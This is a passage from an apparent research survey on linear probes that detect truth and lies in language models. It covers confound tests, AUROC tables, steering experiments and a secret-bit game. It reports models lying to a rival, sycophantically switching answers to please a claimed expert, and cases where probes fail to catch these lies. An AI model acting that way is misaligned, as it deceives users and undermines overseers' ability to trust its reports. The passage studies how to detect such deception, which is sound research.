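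One probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and another from 0.901 to 0.328, while two others hardly changed. The drop isn't just a reaction to text the model would not have written in that context. When the researchers put both answers after the assistant prompt instead, the character's answer was the one out of place, and the probe that had scored 0.328 scored 0.991.

Even with a shared prompt, the true and false answers differ in style. The true ones are in the assistant's voice and the false ones in the character's, so a probe could partly succeed by detecting the assistant's measured tone. The test also does little to separate truth from training frequency, because for most of these characters the true claim is probably the more common one in print.

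### Tests for likelihood, belief and compliance

Von Klinski and colleagues then built three conflict sets to find out what the failing probes detect. Each has 200 or 400 answers, half of them true.

The likelihood test is a quiz in which the user awards a point for each wrong answer. After 16 rounds, with nearly all of them answered wrongly, the user asks whether 11 is prime. By then the model gives "No" a higher probability than "Yes", and the researchers confirmed that the false answer was more likely for every item in the test.

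The persona-belief test uses a persona named Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so. The probe scores two replies, one giving 42 and the other 13. If it tracks Nora's belief, it should score the reply giving 13 higher.

The third test sets truth against instruction compliance, meaning whether an answer does what the prompt asks. In one item, the prompt requires a single integer in square brackets, and the user asks for 7 + 6. The true answer, "(13)", breaks this rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. Other items require round brackets, so the true answer doesn't always have the same bracket shape. The researchers suspected that probes might detect compliance because developers train chat models to be honest, which makes lying a kind of disobedience.

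The probes differ mainly in their training data:

| Probe | What its training examples contrast |
|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger Truth | True and false statements about cities and translations, including negations, as plain text |
| Marks/Bürger Lie | The same statements, as the assistant's reply to a request for a fact |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | The same true statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest |
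| Did-You-Lie | The model's replies when asked whether it has just lied about where a city is |
| DolusChat | Two answers to the same prompt, one repeating and one contradicting information in it |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' own | As Marks/Bürger Lie, plus chemical symbols and true answers that disobey an instruction |

The results below are AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B. In every column, a score near 1 means the probe ranks true answers above false ones.

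| Probe | Likelihood test | Persona-belief test | Compliance test | Personas, original prompts | Personas, shared prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger Truth | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 | 0.628 | 0.607 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Did-You-Lie | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| DolusChat | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.906 | 0.901 |
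| Von Klinski and colleagues' own | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The Marks/Bürger Truth probe's score of 0.982 is good evidence that it does not just detect likelihood, which agrees with what Marks and Tegmark concluded from their "likely" dataset. But before each answer in the quiz, the user's message gives a "factual assessment" that contains the correct answer, so a probe could score well by detecting whether the reply matches that assessment.

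### How the training data explain the scores

The Goldowsky-Dill RepE probe comes from a 2025 paper by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who adapted a method called representation engineering. Its training statements are all true. The "honest" examples come after an instruction to be honest, and the "dishonest" ones come after an instruction to be dishonest. Truth therefore never varies in the training data, but compliance and likelihood do, because a true statement complies with the first instruction and is more likely to come after it than after the second. Consistent with this, the probe scores 0.399 on likelihood and 0.170 on compliance.

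Labels based on instructions also worked poorly in Jayabahu's secret-bit game, where probes trained on them did not consistently rank the model's actual lies.

DolusChat, by Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave, avoids this problem by giving each prompt both a truthful and a dishonest answer. The label therefore can't be predicted from the prompt alone, which may be why the probe is so stable on the personas. However, DolusChat's dishonest answers contradict the system prompt, and so does "(13)" when the system prompt demands square brackets. This could explain the probe's score of 0.032 on compliance, but not its 1.000 on persona belief, where the true answer contradicts a view that the system prompt attributes to Nora.

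The Did-You-Lie probe, from *Did you lie?* (2026), uses system prompts that tell the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then double down. The probe reads the activations at the model's yes or no answer to a follow-up question about whether it lied. Because the model sometimes lies and then denies it, the probe can't succeed just by detecting the word "No". But the label still always matches whether the system prompt told the model to lie.

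The Marks/Bürger Truth probe's training data alone don't explain its 0.070 on compliance, because the training statements are plain text with no instructions to obey. The model's directions for truth and compliance may overlap, as von Klinski and colleagues' suspicion about honesty training would suggest. Logistic regression can adjust its weights to cancel an overlapping feature only if that feature varies in the training data, and compliance didn't vary in this probe's data.

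Compliance also can't be the only reason probes fail on the personas. Eight of the nine earlier probes scored below chance on the compliance test on Llama, yet their scores under the shared persona prompt ranged from 0.325 to 0.901.

Scores on the persona-belief test need particular caution. The Marks/Bürger Lie probe scored 0.791 on Llama, 0.000 on Gemma 3 and 1.000 on Gemma 4. A probe made from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered with "yes" and "no", scored 1.000 on Llama, although it was close to chance on the personas with their original prompts. The test's replies share one sentence template, so the true and false ones may form two tight clusters in activation space. If so, almost any direction would separate them, and it could rank the true ones first or last by accident. A score of 0 would then be only weak evidence that a probe follows Nora's belief, and a score of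 1 would be only weak evidence that it follows the truth.

### Training on true answers that disobey

Von Klinski and colleagues train their own probe on the Marks/Bürger Lie data plus "forced-opposite" questions, which make up a third of the training data. In one example, the system prompt instructs the model to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set includes both answers and labels "Yes" as honest. The models assign more than 99 percent of the probability to the instructed answer, so truth conflicts with both compliance and likelihood in these examples.

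The perfect scores on the conflict sets are partly a result of the probe's training, as the researchers acknowledge. It had already trained on data in which compliance and likelihood conflicted with truth, so these two tests mainly show that what it learned carries over to quizzes and brackets. The personas are a fairer test because the training data contains no characters. Under the shared prompt, the probe scored 0.976 on Llama, 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4, which is strong evidence that it does not detect local completion or writer belief.

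On Llama, most of the gain on the personas came from changing the token the probe reads. The original Marks/Bürger Truth probe reads the last token of the statement. Moving it to the marker that ends the assistant's turn raised its shared-prompt score from 0.607 to 0.898. With the training statements in chat format, the score was 0.885, and adding forced-opposite questions on the same subjects raised it to 0.975. The forced-opposite questions mattered more for compliance, where the score went from 0.105 to 1.000, and for the Gemma models, where the Marks/Bürger Lie probe scored only 0.668 and 0.215 on the personas.

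The probe did worst on some of the fictional characters. Under the shared prompt, it scored 0.892 on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3 for the wizard from the Harry Potter books. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that a model's facts about a thoroughly described fictional world may be entangled with its facts about the real one. The training-frequency hypothesis could also explain the result, since claims about magical creatures are common in print. Counting how often each character's claims appear in a corpus would help distinguish the two explanations.

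A probe that passes every known conflict test may still fail a new one. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance, but only 0.171 on the personas under a shared prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounders probably remain.

The follow-up question could be part of the problem. Under the shared prompt, the model plays a flat-earther, so if it says that the Earth is round and is then asked "Did you lie?", the answer in character is yes. The probe may therefore detect whether the character has misreported its own belief, which would be a form of the writer-belief hypothesis. The Nora test could miss this because its prompt presents her view as a private opinion that the reply need not follow. One could check by addressing the follow-up question explicitly to the assistant, outside its role.

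### Correct answers that the model rejects

Since von Klinski and colleagues used only questions that the assistant answers correctly, their results can't distinguish truth from the assistant's belief. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) studied answers on which the two differ. Lu had four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters solve maths problems and name the actors who played given film roles, answering each question eight times. Lu kept the questions that a model had answered both correctly and incorrectly, and picked one answer of each kind.

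The model then judged each answer in reply to "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" Lu kept only pairs where the model gave at least 70 percent of the probability to either "Yes" or "No" for both answers. The activations came from the last token of each answer, before this question appeared.

The conflict set consists of correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. A probe should score the correct answers higher if it detects correctness, and the wrong answers higher if it detects the model's own judgement.

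Lu first fitted a mean-difference direction between correct and wrong answers, using only correctness labels. When Lu fitted it on maths and tested it on films, or the reverse, it scored the endorsed wrong answers higher in all eight comparisons, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874 for this reversed ranking. The direction had thus mostly followed the model's own judgement.

Lu next calculated separate directions for correctness and self-judgement. The correctness direction averages two differences between correct and wrong answers, one among answers the model endorsed and one among answers it rejected. The self-judgement direction averages two differences between endorsed and rejected answers, one among correct answers and one among wrong ones. The table gives each direction's AUROC for its own property on the other subject's conflict set. The last column gives the AUROC for correctness on the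 same set when answers are scored by their average log probability per token.

| Model | Fitted on | Tested on | Self-judgement direction | Correctness direction | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | Films | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.692 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films | Maths | 0.670 | 0.368 | 0.417 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths | Films | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.645 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films | Maths | 0.572 | 0.434 | 0.487 |
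| Qwen2.5-14B | Maths | Films | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.562 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films | Maths | 0.781 | 0.215 | 0.420 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Maths | Films | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.546 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films | Maths | 0.776 | 0.441 | 0.232 |

The self-judgement direction transferred every time, but the correctness direction ranked answers the wrong way round every time. Lu found the same patterns when applying the directions to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and TruthfulQA.

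Likelihood does not explain this result. On the film questions, the correct answers in the conflict set tended to have higher log probability, yet the correctness direction still scored the wrong ones higher. Adjusting the scores for log probability and answer length did not remove the self-judgement direction's advantage in any of the eight comparisons.

### Why a correctness direction can reverse

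The activations may still contain information about correctness when the ranking is reversed. Even with a balanced training set, likelihood can distort a mean-difference probe if the vector for likelihood overlaps with the one for truth, and self-judgement can do the same here. If c is the vector for correctness and j the one for self-judgement, the correctness direction ranks wrong but endorsed answers above correct but unendorsed ones whenever c·j is greater than |c|², for example when j is three times as long as c and at 60 degrees to it.

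Another of Lu's analyses supports this reading. Lu compared answers to the same question and estimated the effect of correctness on the score with self-judgement held fixed. Correct answers scored higher on the transferred correctness direction in all eight cases, but the effect of self-judgement was two to four times as large. A classifier trained to ignore self-judgement might recover correctness better, but Lu tested only simple average differences, which do not cancel overlapping features.

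### If the writer is the model

When a model answers as the ordinary assistant, the current writer is the model itself, so its self-judgement is the closest available measure of what the writer believes. Lu's results match what the writer-belief hypothesis predicts and count against the view that mean-difference directions mainly track facts about the world.

These results are weaker evidence about a model's default belief. Each model had given both a right and a wrong answer to every question Lu used, so it may have had no consistent answer, and it judged only one particular reply. Lu also notes that a "Yes" may reflect commitment to an answer already given rather than a check of whether it is correct. The sample is also unusual by design. Llama, for instance, rejected 1,853 of its 2,780 correct film answers, but we can't infer from this how often it would do so in ordinary use.

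*Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe on a model's first answers in conversations, froze it and applied it to the same questions after the user spoke again. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's scores moved with the answer the model kept. The facts had not changed, so the shift in scores fits a probe that reads what the model currently maintains. Local completion could also explain the shift, because the answer a model keeps is usually the likely one.

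### Lies that please an expert

A model can also change its answer to agree with a user. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether truth probes detect this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026). They first asked Llama 3.3 70B science and maths questions without context to find its own answers, then asked again with a biography in which the user claimed expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics from Berkeley, and stated an answer.

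In the "lying" examples, the user preferred a different answer and the model switched to it, which happened 8.5 percent of the time. In the matching honest examples, the same user preferred the model's original answer and the model gave it again.

Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements. They labelled fictional statements such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true. Probes trained on any one of the five types worked well on the others, but their AUROC on the sycophantic lies was only about 0.55.

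This near-chance score fits several explanations. In both halves of the test, the model agrees with the user and gives an answer it chose itself, so likelihood and compliance should differ little between them. A probe that detected either one would score close to 0.5.

The model's belief may also have changed. A physics professor's opinion is evidence about a physics question, and Llama switched answers more often when it had been less confident. If the expert's opinion changed the model's belief, the new answer was not a lie, and a probe for the current writer's belief should not flag it. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions on which the model had originally been confident, or only those it had originally answered correctly. But both filters rely on the model's responses before it was given the expert's opinion, so neither can show whether that opinion changed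 its belief.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) comes closer to testing this, because it compares a model's answer under pressure with a belief the researchers had elicited from it. The researchers trained probes on up to 152,980 examples. On Qwen3.5-9B and larger models, one type of probe was almost perfect at detecting whether the answer matched the belief. A score based on the model's own report of whether it had been truthful did about as well on these models, though worse on some others. The failure on sycophantic lies is therefore not a general limit on probes, and broader training data may help.

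The original failure may also depend on chat training. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base models, which are trained only to predict text. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement (all but the ethical ones) detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.74 in the 70B base model and 0.62 in its chat version. For Llama's 8B model, the figures were 0.74 and 0.59. The researchers suggest that chat training moves the representation of sycophantic lies away from that of other falsehoods. In Qwen models, the difference appeared only when the team penalised large probe weights more heavily.

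### When telling the truth counts as lying

Ying and colleagues also placed true and false statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." They labelled the true statements as lies and the false ones as honest, because the user expects falsehoods. The probes trained on ordinary statements again scored about 0.55.

The researchers call this a failure to detect lying. With these labels, a probe that detected literal truth would score 0, and one that detected compliance or likelihood would score 1. These probes scored 0.55, which suggests that they respond to both, or that the unusual instruction disrupts them.

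A probe trained on all the datasets together performed about as well on each dataset as the best individual probes. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist and that probes trained on a single dataset had failed to find them. But the joint probe can't be detecting literal truth alone, because to fit these labels it must score a true statement high after an ordinary request for a fact and low after the request to be dishonest. The researchers evaluated it on held-out examples from the same datasets, and they warn that new kinds of deception may still evade broadly trained probes.

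Von Klinski and colleagues made the opposite choice with their forced-opposite questions. When the system prompt demands a wrong answer, they label the right answer honest, and their probe also succeeds. Models' activations thus seem to contain enough information for a linear probe to learn either label. The researcher largely decides, by choosing the labels, whether such a probe measures factual correctness or agreement with what the user expects.

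### Comparing and erasing directions

To explain why some probes transfer and others do not, Ying and colleagues compared their directions. Ordinary cosine similarity was near zero for most pairs, including definitional and empirical truth, although a probe trained on the first had an AUROC of 0.99 on the second. They replaced it with Mahalanobis cosine similarity,

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

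where a and b are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This explained 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 percent for ordinary cosine similarity.

This measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, or their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. A probe whose scores closely follow those of an accurate probe will also be accurate, which helps explain the measure's success. The result still shows that many pairs of truth probes classify statements alike even though their directions are almost perpendicular. The study of historical personas found that the directions for truth and for what a persona would endorse were almost perpendicular, but that angle alone does not show that the two directions classify statements differently.

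Ying and colleagues then looked for directions that work on wider or narrower ranges of datasets. They used concept erasure, which removes the information that a linear probe uses. They trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The first direction was between 85 and 100 percent accurate on every dataset, and the next few also worked across them. As with Roger's 20 CCS probes, though, directions at right angles to one another may all be detecting the same feature.

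After removing the shared directions, they trained probes on one dataset at a time. Most of these probes remained accurate on the kind of statement they were trained on but were close to chance on the others. This is better evidence for separate features, because the probes classify the same statements differently.

A second experiment used a method called LEACE to erase all the linear information about truth in one of the five kinds of statement. New probes trained on that kind did no better than chance, while new probes for the other kinds remained almost perfect on their own data. Erasing a direction shared by all five kinds would have damaged those probes too. But transfer among the remaining kinds became uneven. A probe trained on one of them might still work on some of the others and fail completely on the rest, which suggests that different groups of datasets share different directions.

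Ying and colleagues call this range, from directions that work everywhere to directions that work on only one dataset, the truthfulness spectrum. The directions that work on only one dataset may have little to do with truth. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the statements, and it made the false ones by adding "not", changing a number or substituting a wrong detail. A probe could learn wording that marks falsehoods in one dataset. It would then pass on held-out examples from that dataset and fail elsewhere, as these probes did. The researchers acknowledge that their generated data may contain such clues. Testing these directions on statements of the same kind from another source would show whether they detect a kind of truth or a feature of how Gemini writes falsehoods.

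## What happens when activations are changed

A probe that passes every conflict test still shows only that the activations contain some information. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers change the activations and see whether the model's answers change. The usual method, called steering, replaces an activation x with x + αθ, where θ is the probe's direction and α sets the size of the change. The model then finishes its computation from the altered activation. If a positive α makes the model call more statements true and a negative α makes it call more of them false, its later layers must respond to something along θ.

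### Turning false statements into true ones

Marks and Tegmark first looked for the activations that affect whether a model labels a statement TRUE or FALSE. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled statements about cities, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced one activation at a time with the matching one from a prompt that named Toronto instead, making the statement true. Replacing activations in three groups moved the answer towards TRUE. One group probably represented the city, and another, at the end of the prompt, already encoded the model's answer. The third was over the statement's last word and full stop, where researchers usually apply truth probes.

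They steered this third group using Spanish translations. The prompt labels "'fruta' means 'goat'" FALSE and "'carne' means 'meat'" TRUE, then gives a third translation for the model to judge. The researchers added θ if this translation was false and subtracted it if it was true. If D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the effect on false statements is

effect = (D_steered false − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

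For example, if D is −0.4 for false statements, 0.6 for true ones and 0.3 for steered false ones, the effect is 0.7. An effect of 1 means the model labels steered false statements true as confidently as it does unsteered true ones. For steered true statements, the calculation is the same with true and false swapped. The table gives the effects of mean-difference directions.

| Training set | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
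|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| "Likely" passages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Directions derived from statements about cities and numbers changed the model's verdicts on Spanish vocabulary, so the model must use something these subjects share. But the "likely" direction, derived from passages without truth labels, also had large effects. On the 70B model, it was more effective than the city direction at changing verdicts on false statements to "true".

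Marks and Tegmark suggest that the "likely" direction worked because truth and likelihood are strongly correlated in the translations. They leave open why the direction was so effective even though its probe classified statements poorly. A large effect in this experiment doesn't show that a direction represents truth.

They were also surprised that adding "smaller than" sentences weakened the effect of the 13B direction, although it made the probe more accurate on translations. The length of the vector added to the activations may explain this. The two kinds of comparison separate along opposite directions in the 13B model, so averaging them largely cancels the difference and leaves a short vector. In the 70B model, where they share a direction, the extra sentences barely changed the effect.

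The length of the push may also explain part of the gap between probing methods. On the 13B model, the city direction from logistic regression had effects of only 0.13 and 0.19. Marks and Tegmark scaled each push so that it would raise the probe's score for the average false training statement to its score for the average true one. For logistic regression, the resulting push is only the part of the mean difference that lies along the probe's weights, so it is shorter than the full difference unless the difference and the weights are parallel.

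Later work suggests that length isn't the whole explanation. Schouten and colleagues gave all their pushes the same length, and logistic regression still had a smaller effect than the mean difference. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that probes trained without a penalty on large weights (regularization) favour features that do not steer the model as expected.

### Steering answers to misleading questions

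In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used steering to make a model's written answers more truthful. They trained a probe on the output of every attention head in LLaMA-7B, using right and wrong answers from TruthfulQA, and selected the heads with the most accurate probes. As the model wrote each token, they pushed these heads' outputs towards the average for truthful answers. They measured the strength of the push, α, in standard deviations of each head's activations along the direction of the push.

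| Direction | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|
| No steering | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| CCS | 33.4% |
| Probe weights | 34.8% |
| Mean difference | 42.3% |

The random direction and the mean difference both worked best at α = 20, so a shift of that strength in an arbitrary direction does not explain the gain. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, the score doubled from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. Answers had to be informative as well as truthful, because "I have no comment" counts as truthful and strong steering produced more such replies.

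TruthfulQA targets misconceptions, so pushing the model towards common claims should have made its answers worse. The result is therefore some evidence against the training-frequency hypothesis, though these probes, like those of Haller and colleagues, were trained on TruthfulQA and could have learned to favour uncommon claims. Li and colleagues also applied the same directions to other question sets without retraining. Accuracy rose from 46.6 to 51.3 percent on Natural Questions, from 89.6 to 91.1 percent on TriviaQA and from 35.7 to 40.2 percent on MMLU. GPT-4 had generated the wrong answers in the first two sets to be as plausible as possible, so a preference for uncommon claims is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

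The score may have risen because steering made the model continue the text as a more careful author would, without changing its assessment of any particular claim. Putting truthful example answers in the prompt raised LLaMA's score to 49.5 percent, compared with 43.5 percent for steering based on the same amount of data.

Later attempts to steer with truth directions had mixed results. Adarsh and colleagues used mean-difference directions to switch almost every true-or-false label in three of their four models, at the best-performing layer and strength. Ying and colleagues found that directions specific to one kind of statement steered better than general ones. The benefit came mainly from raising the model's confidence in answers that were already correct, not from correcting wrong ones.

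*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run the same layers several times. It tried seven ways to steer them towards correct answers, including a probe's weights and the mean difference. In small evaluations, the outputs changed, but not in the intended direction.

### Moving a premise

A truth direction might also affect what a model infers from a statement. To test this, Schouten and colleagues reused their science questions, in which the premises support one answer and contradict another. They shifted the premises' activations towards "false" in layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, at the word that affirmed each premise and the full stop after it. They did not change the hypothesis's activations, and they scored the hypothesis with the same direction.

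Answers that the premise supported became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and answers it contradicted became more probable. If the change to the activations had merely spread to later words, both probabilities should have moved in the same direction. That they didn't suggests the model used the altered premise to assess the answer.

But the writer-belief explanation predicts the same result, since a writer who seems to doubt the premises should also seem less likely to accept the answer. The experiment also measured the probe's score for the hypothesis rather than the model's answer, so it shows that one internal state influences another but doesn't directly show an effect on behaviour.

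### The same push after different conversations

The effect of steering can depend on the conversation before it. Lampinen and colleagues' main probe read activations over "Yes" or "No", too late to influence the choice between them. So for steering, they fitted a different direction at the token before the answer, to predict which of the two would follow. They used general factual questions, with and without the opposite-day prompt.

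Without a conversation, the push made "Yes" more likely on questions about both chakras and consciousness. It made "No" more likely after the chakras conversation, but still made "Yes" more likely after the consciousness conversation. Both conversations had reversed the main probe's ranking of answers on their topics, so a reversed ranking does not reliably predict a reversed steering effect.

If the direction had simply raised the probability of the word "Yes", it should have done so in every context. Later layers must have processed the same change differently after the chakras conversation. Naming a direction after its effect in short prompts is therefore risky. The result is weaker evidence about the main probe's direction, because the two directions come from different positions and may play different roles, as Lampinen and colleagues point out.

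### What a successful push can show

Steering results can establish that a model uses something along a direction, but a direction may combine several features. In the earlier worked example, a mean-difference probe learned θ = 2v_T + 1.8v_L, a blend of truth and likelihood. Suppose the model's later layers reach a verdict from the sum r·x, where r is a list of weights. Adding θ changes that sum by

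r·θ = 2(r·v_T) + 1.8(r·v_L)

If the later layers don't use truth, the first term is zero, but the push can still change the verdict through the second term, likelihood.

Steering along directions that represent something other than truth can also change a model's answers. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) steered models along a direction for the answer they had settled on before writing out their reasoning. This flipped more answers than steering along orthogonal directions, though that had a noticeable effect too. Zhu and colleagues trained probes on what story characters believe, then used the probes' directions to improve a model's answers about those beliefs. We would therefore expect steering to work whether a direction represents truth, the expected answer or somebody's belief.

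Pushing activations along a direction may shift all of a model's output probabilities, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose a control that compares the change in log probability for correct tokens with the change for random ones. If a push raises the log probability of correct tokens by 0.8 and that of random tokens by 0.7, for instance, only the difference of 0.1 counts as an effect on correctness. This rules out a general shift in probabilities, but a direction that tracks the expected answer would still pass the test whenever that answer is correct.

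### Making the hypotheses predict opposite answers

To tell truth from a rival, researchers need a question whose answer should move one way if the push makes the claim seem truer and the other way if it increases the rival quantity. They could push the activations at the end of a claim towards "true" and then ask one of these questions:

| Rival | Text and question | If the direction carries truth | If it carries the rival |
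|---|---|---|---|
| Local completion | After a quiz that rewards wrong answers: "Would a player who wants points give this answer?" | More "No" | More "Yes" |
| Training frequency | After a claim that may be a myth: "Is this a common misconception?" | More "No" | More "Yes" |
| Writer belief | After a claim on a subject the writer always gets wrong: "Does the writer believe this?" | More "No" | More "Yes" |
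| Quoted speaker | The same, with a quoted brother who is always wrong: "Does the brother believe this?" | More "No" | More "Yes" |

Each question would also need a reversed version, such as "Does the writer reject this?", because steering that only makes the model more likely to answer "Yes" would otherwise look like evidence for the rival explanation. The model would also have to answer the questions well without steering.

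Much of the material already exists. Von Klinski and colleagues' quiz could supply the first row, and the historical errors in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* could be adapted for the third.

### Steering the secret-bit game

Among these studies, Jayabahu's comes closest to such a test. In the secret-bit game, the model reverses the bit when answering a rival. A push towards 1 should therefore make it answer 0 more often if the push changes the bit before the reversal, and 1 more often if it changes the answer itself.

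Jayabahu steered an instructed Gemma-2-9B at layer 32 and looked at rival trials where the true bit was 1. Changing the push from strongly negative to strongly positive along the direction fitted on ally trials raised the share of 1 answers from 0.17 to 0.93. Pushing along the direction fitted on both kinds of trial, which recovers the bit better, moved the share only between 0.37 and 0.52. At layer 24, a strong positive push along either direction made the model answer 1 on every rival trial, and a strong negative push made it always answer 0.

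The same pattern appeared when an instructed Qwen2.5-14B had to work out the bit. Moderate pushes along the ally-fitted direction made the model answer 1 more often, which raised the share of truthful answers from 0.53 to 0.69 when the bit was 1 and lowered it from 0.19 to 0.11 when the bit was 0.

These results are more consistent with a direction that represents the answer than with one that represents a bit the model has yet to reverse, but they are not conclusive. Jayabahu points out that every trial received the same push, so the experiment cannot distinguish a bias towards one answer from use of the true bit. The steered layers may also come after the reversal, where any remaining truth feature might affect the answer directly.

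Removing the direction did not change the reward-trained Gemma's behaviour, but a newly trained probe could still recover the bit perfectly, so the model could have used the bit too. Removing up to eight directions made the bit harder to recover, but not impossible. Swapping whole activations between trials flipped every answer, but the swap replaces the bit, the role and the prescribed answer together.

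A more selective swap could avoid these problems. *Pretty Linear Liars* tests directions for people's birth years by transplanting only the part of the activation that lies along the direction from one person to another. Applied to the secret-bit game, the swap would be

x_new = x + [(x_source − x)·v]v

where v is the direction scaled to length 1. The source would be an ally trial and x the activation from a rival trial. At a layer before the model reverses the bit, the predictions are:

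| Bit on the ally trial | Bit on the rival trial | Rival answer before the swap | After, if v carries truth | After, if v carries the prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two accounts differ in every row, and a general bias towards 1 or 0 would fit neither. The swap also keeps the value along v within the range the model normally produces. But it would not distinguish truth from the writer's belief, because a writer who lies to a rival still believes the true bit. Distinguishing them would require a persona in the game who is mistaken about the bit.
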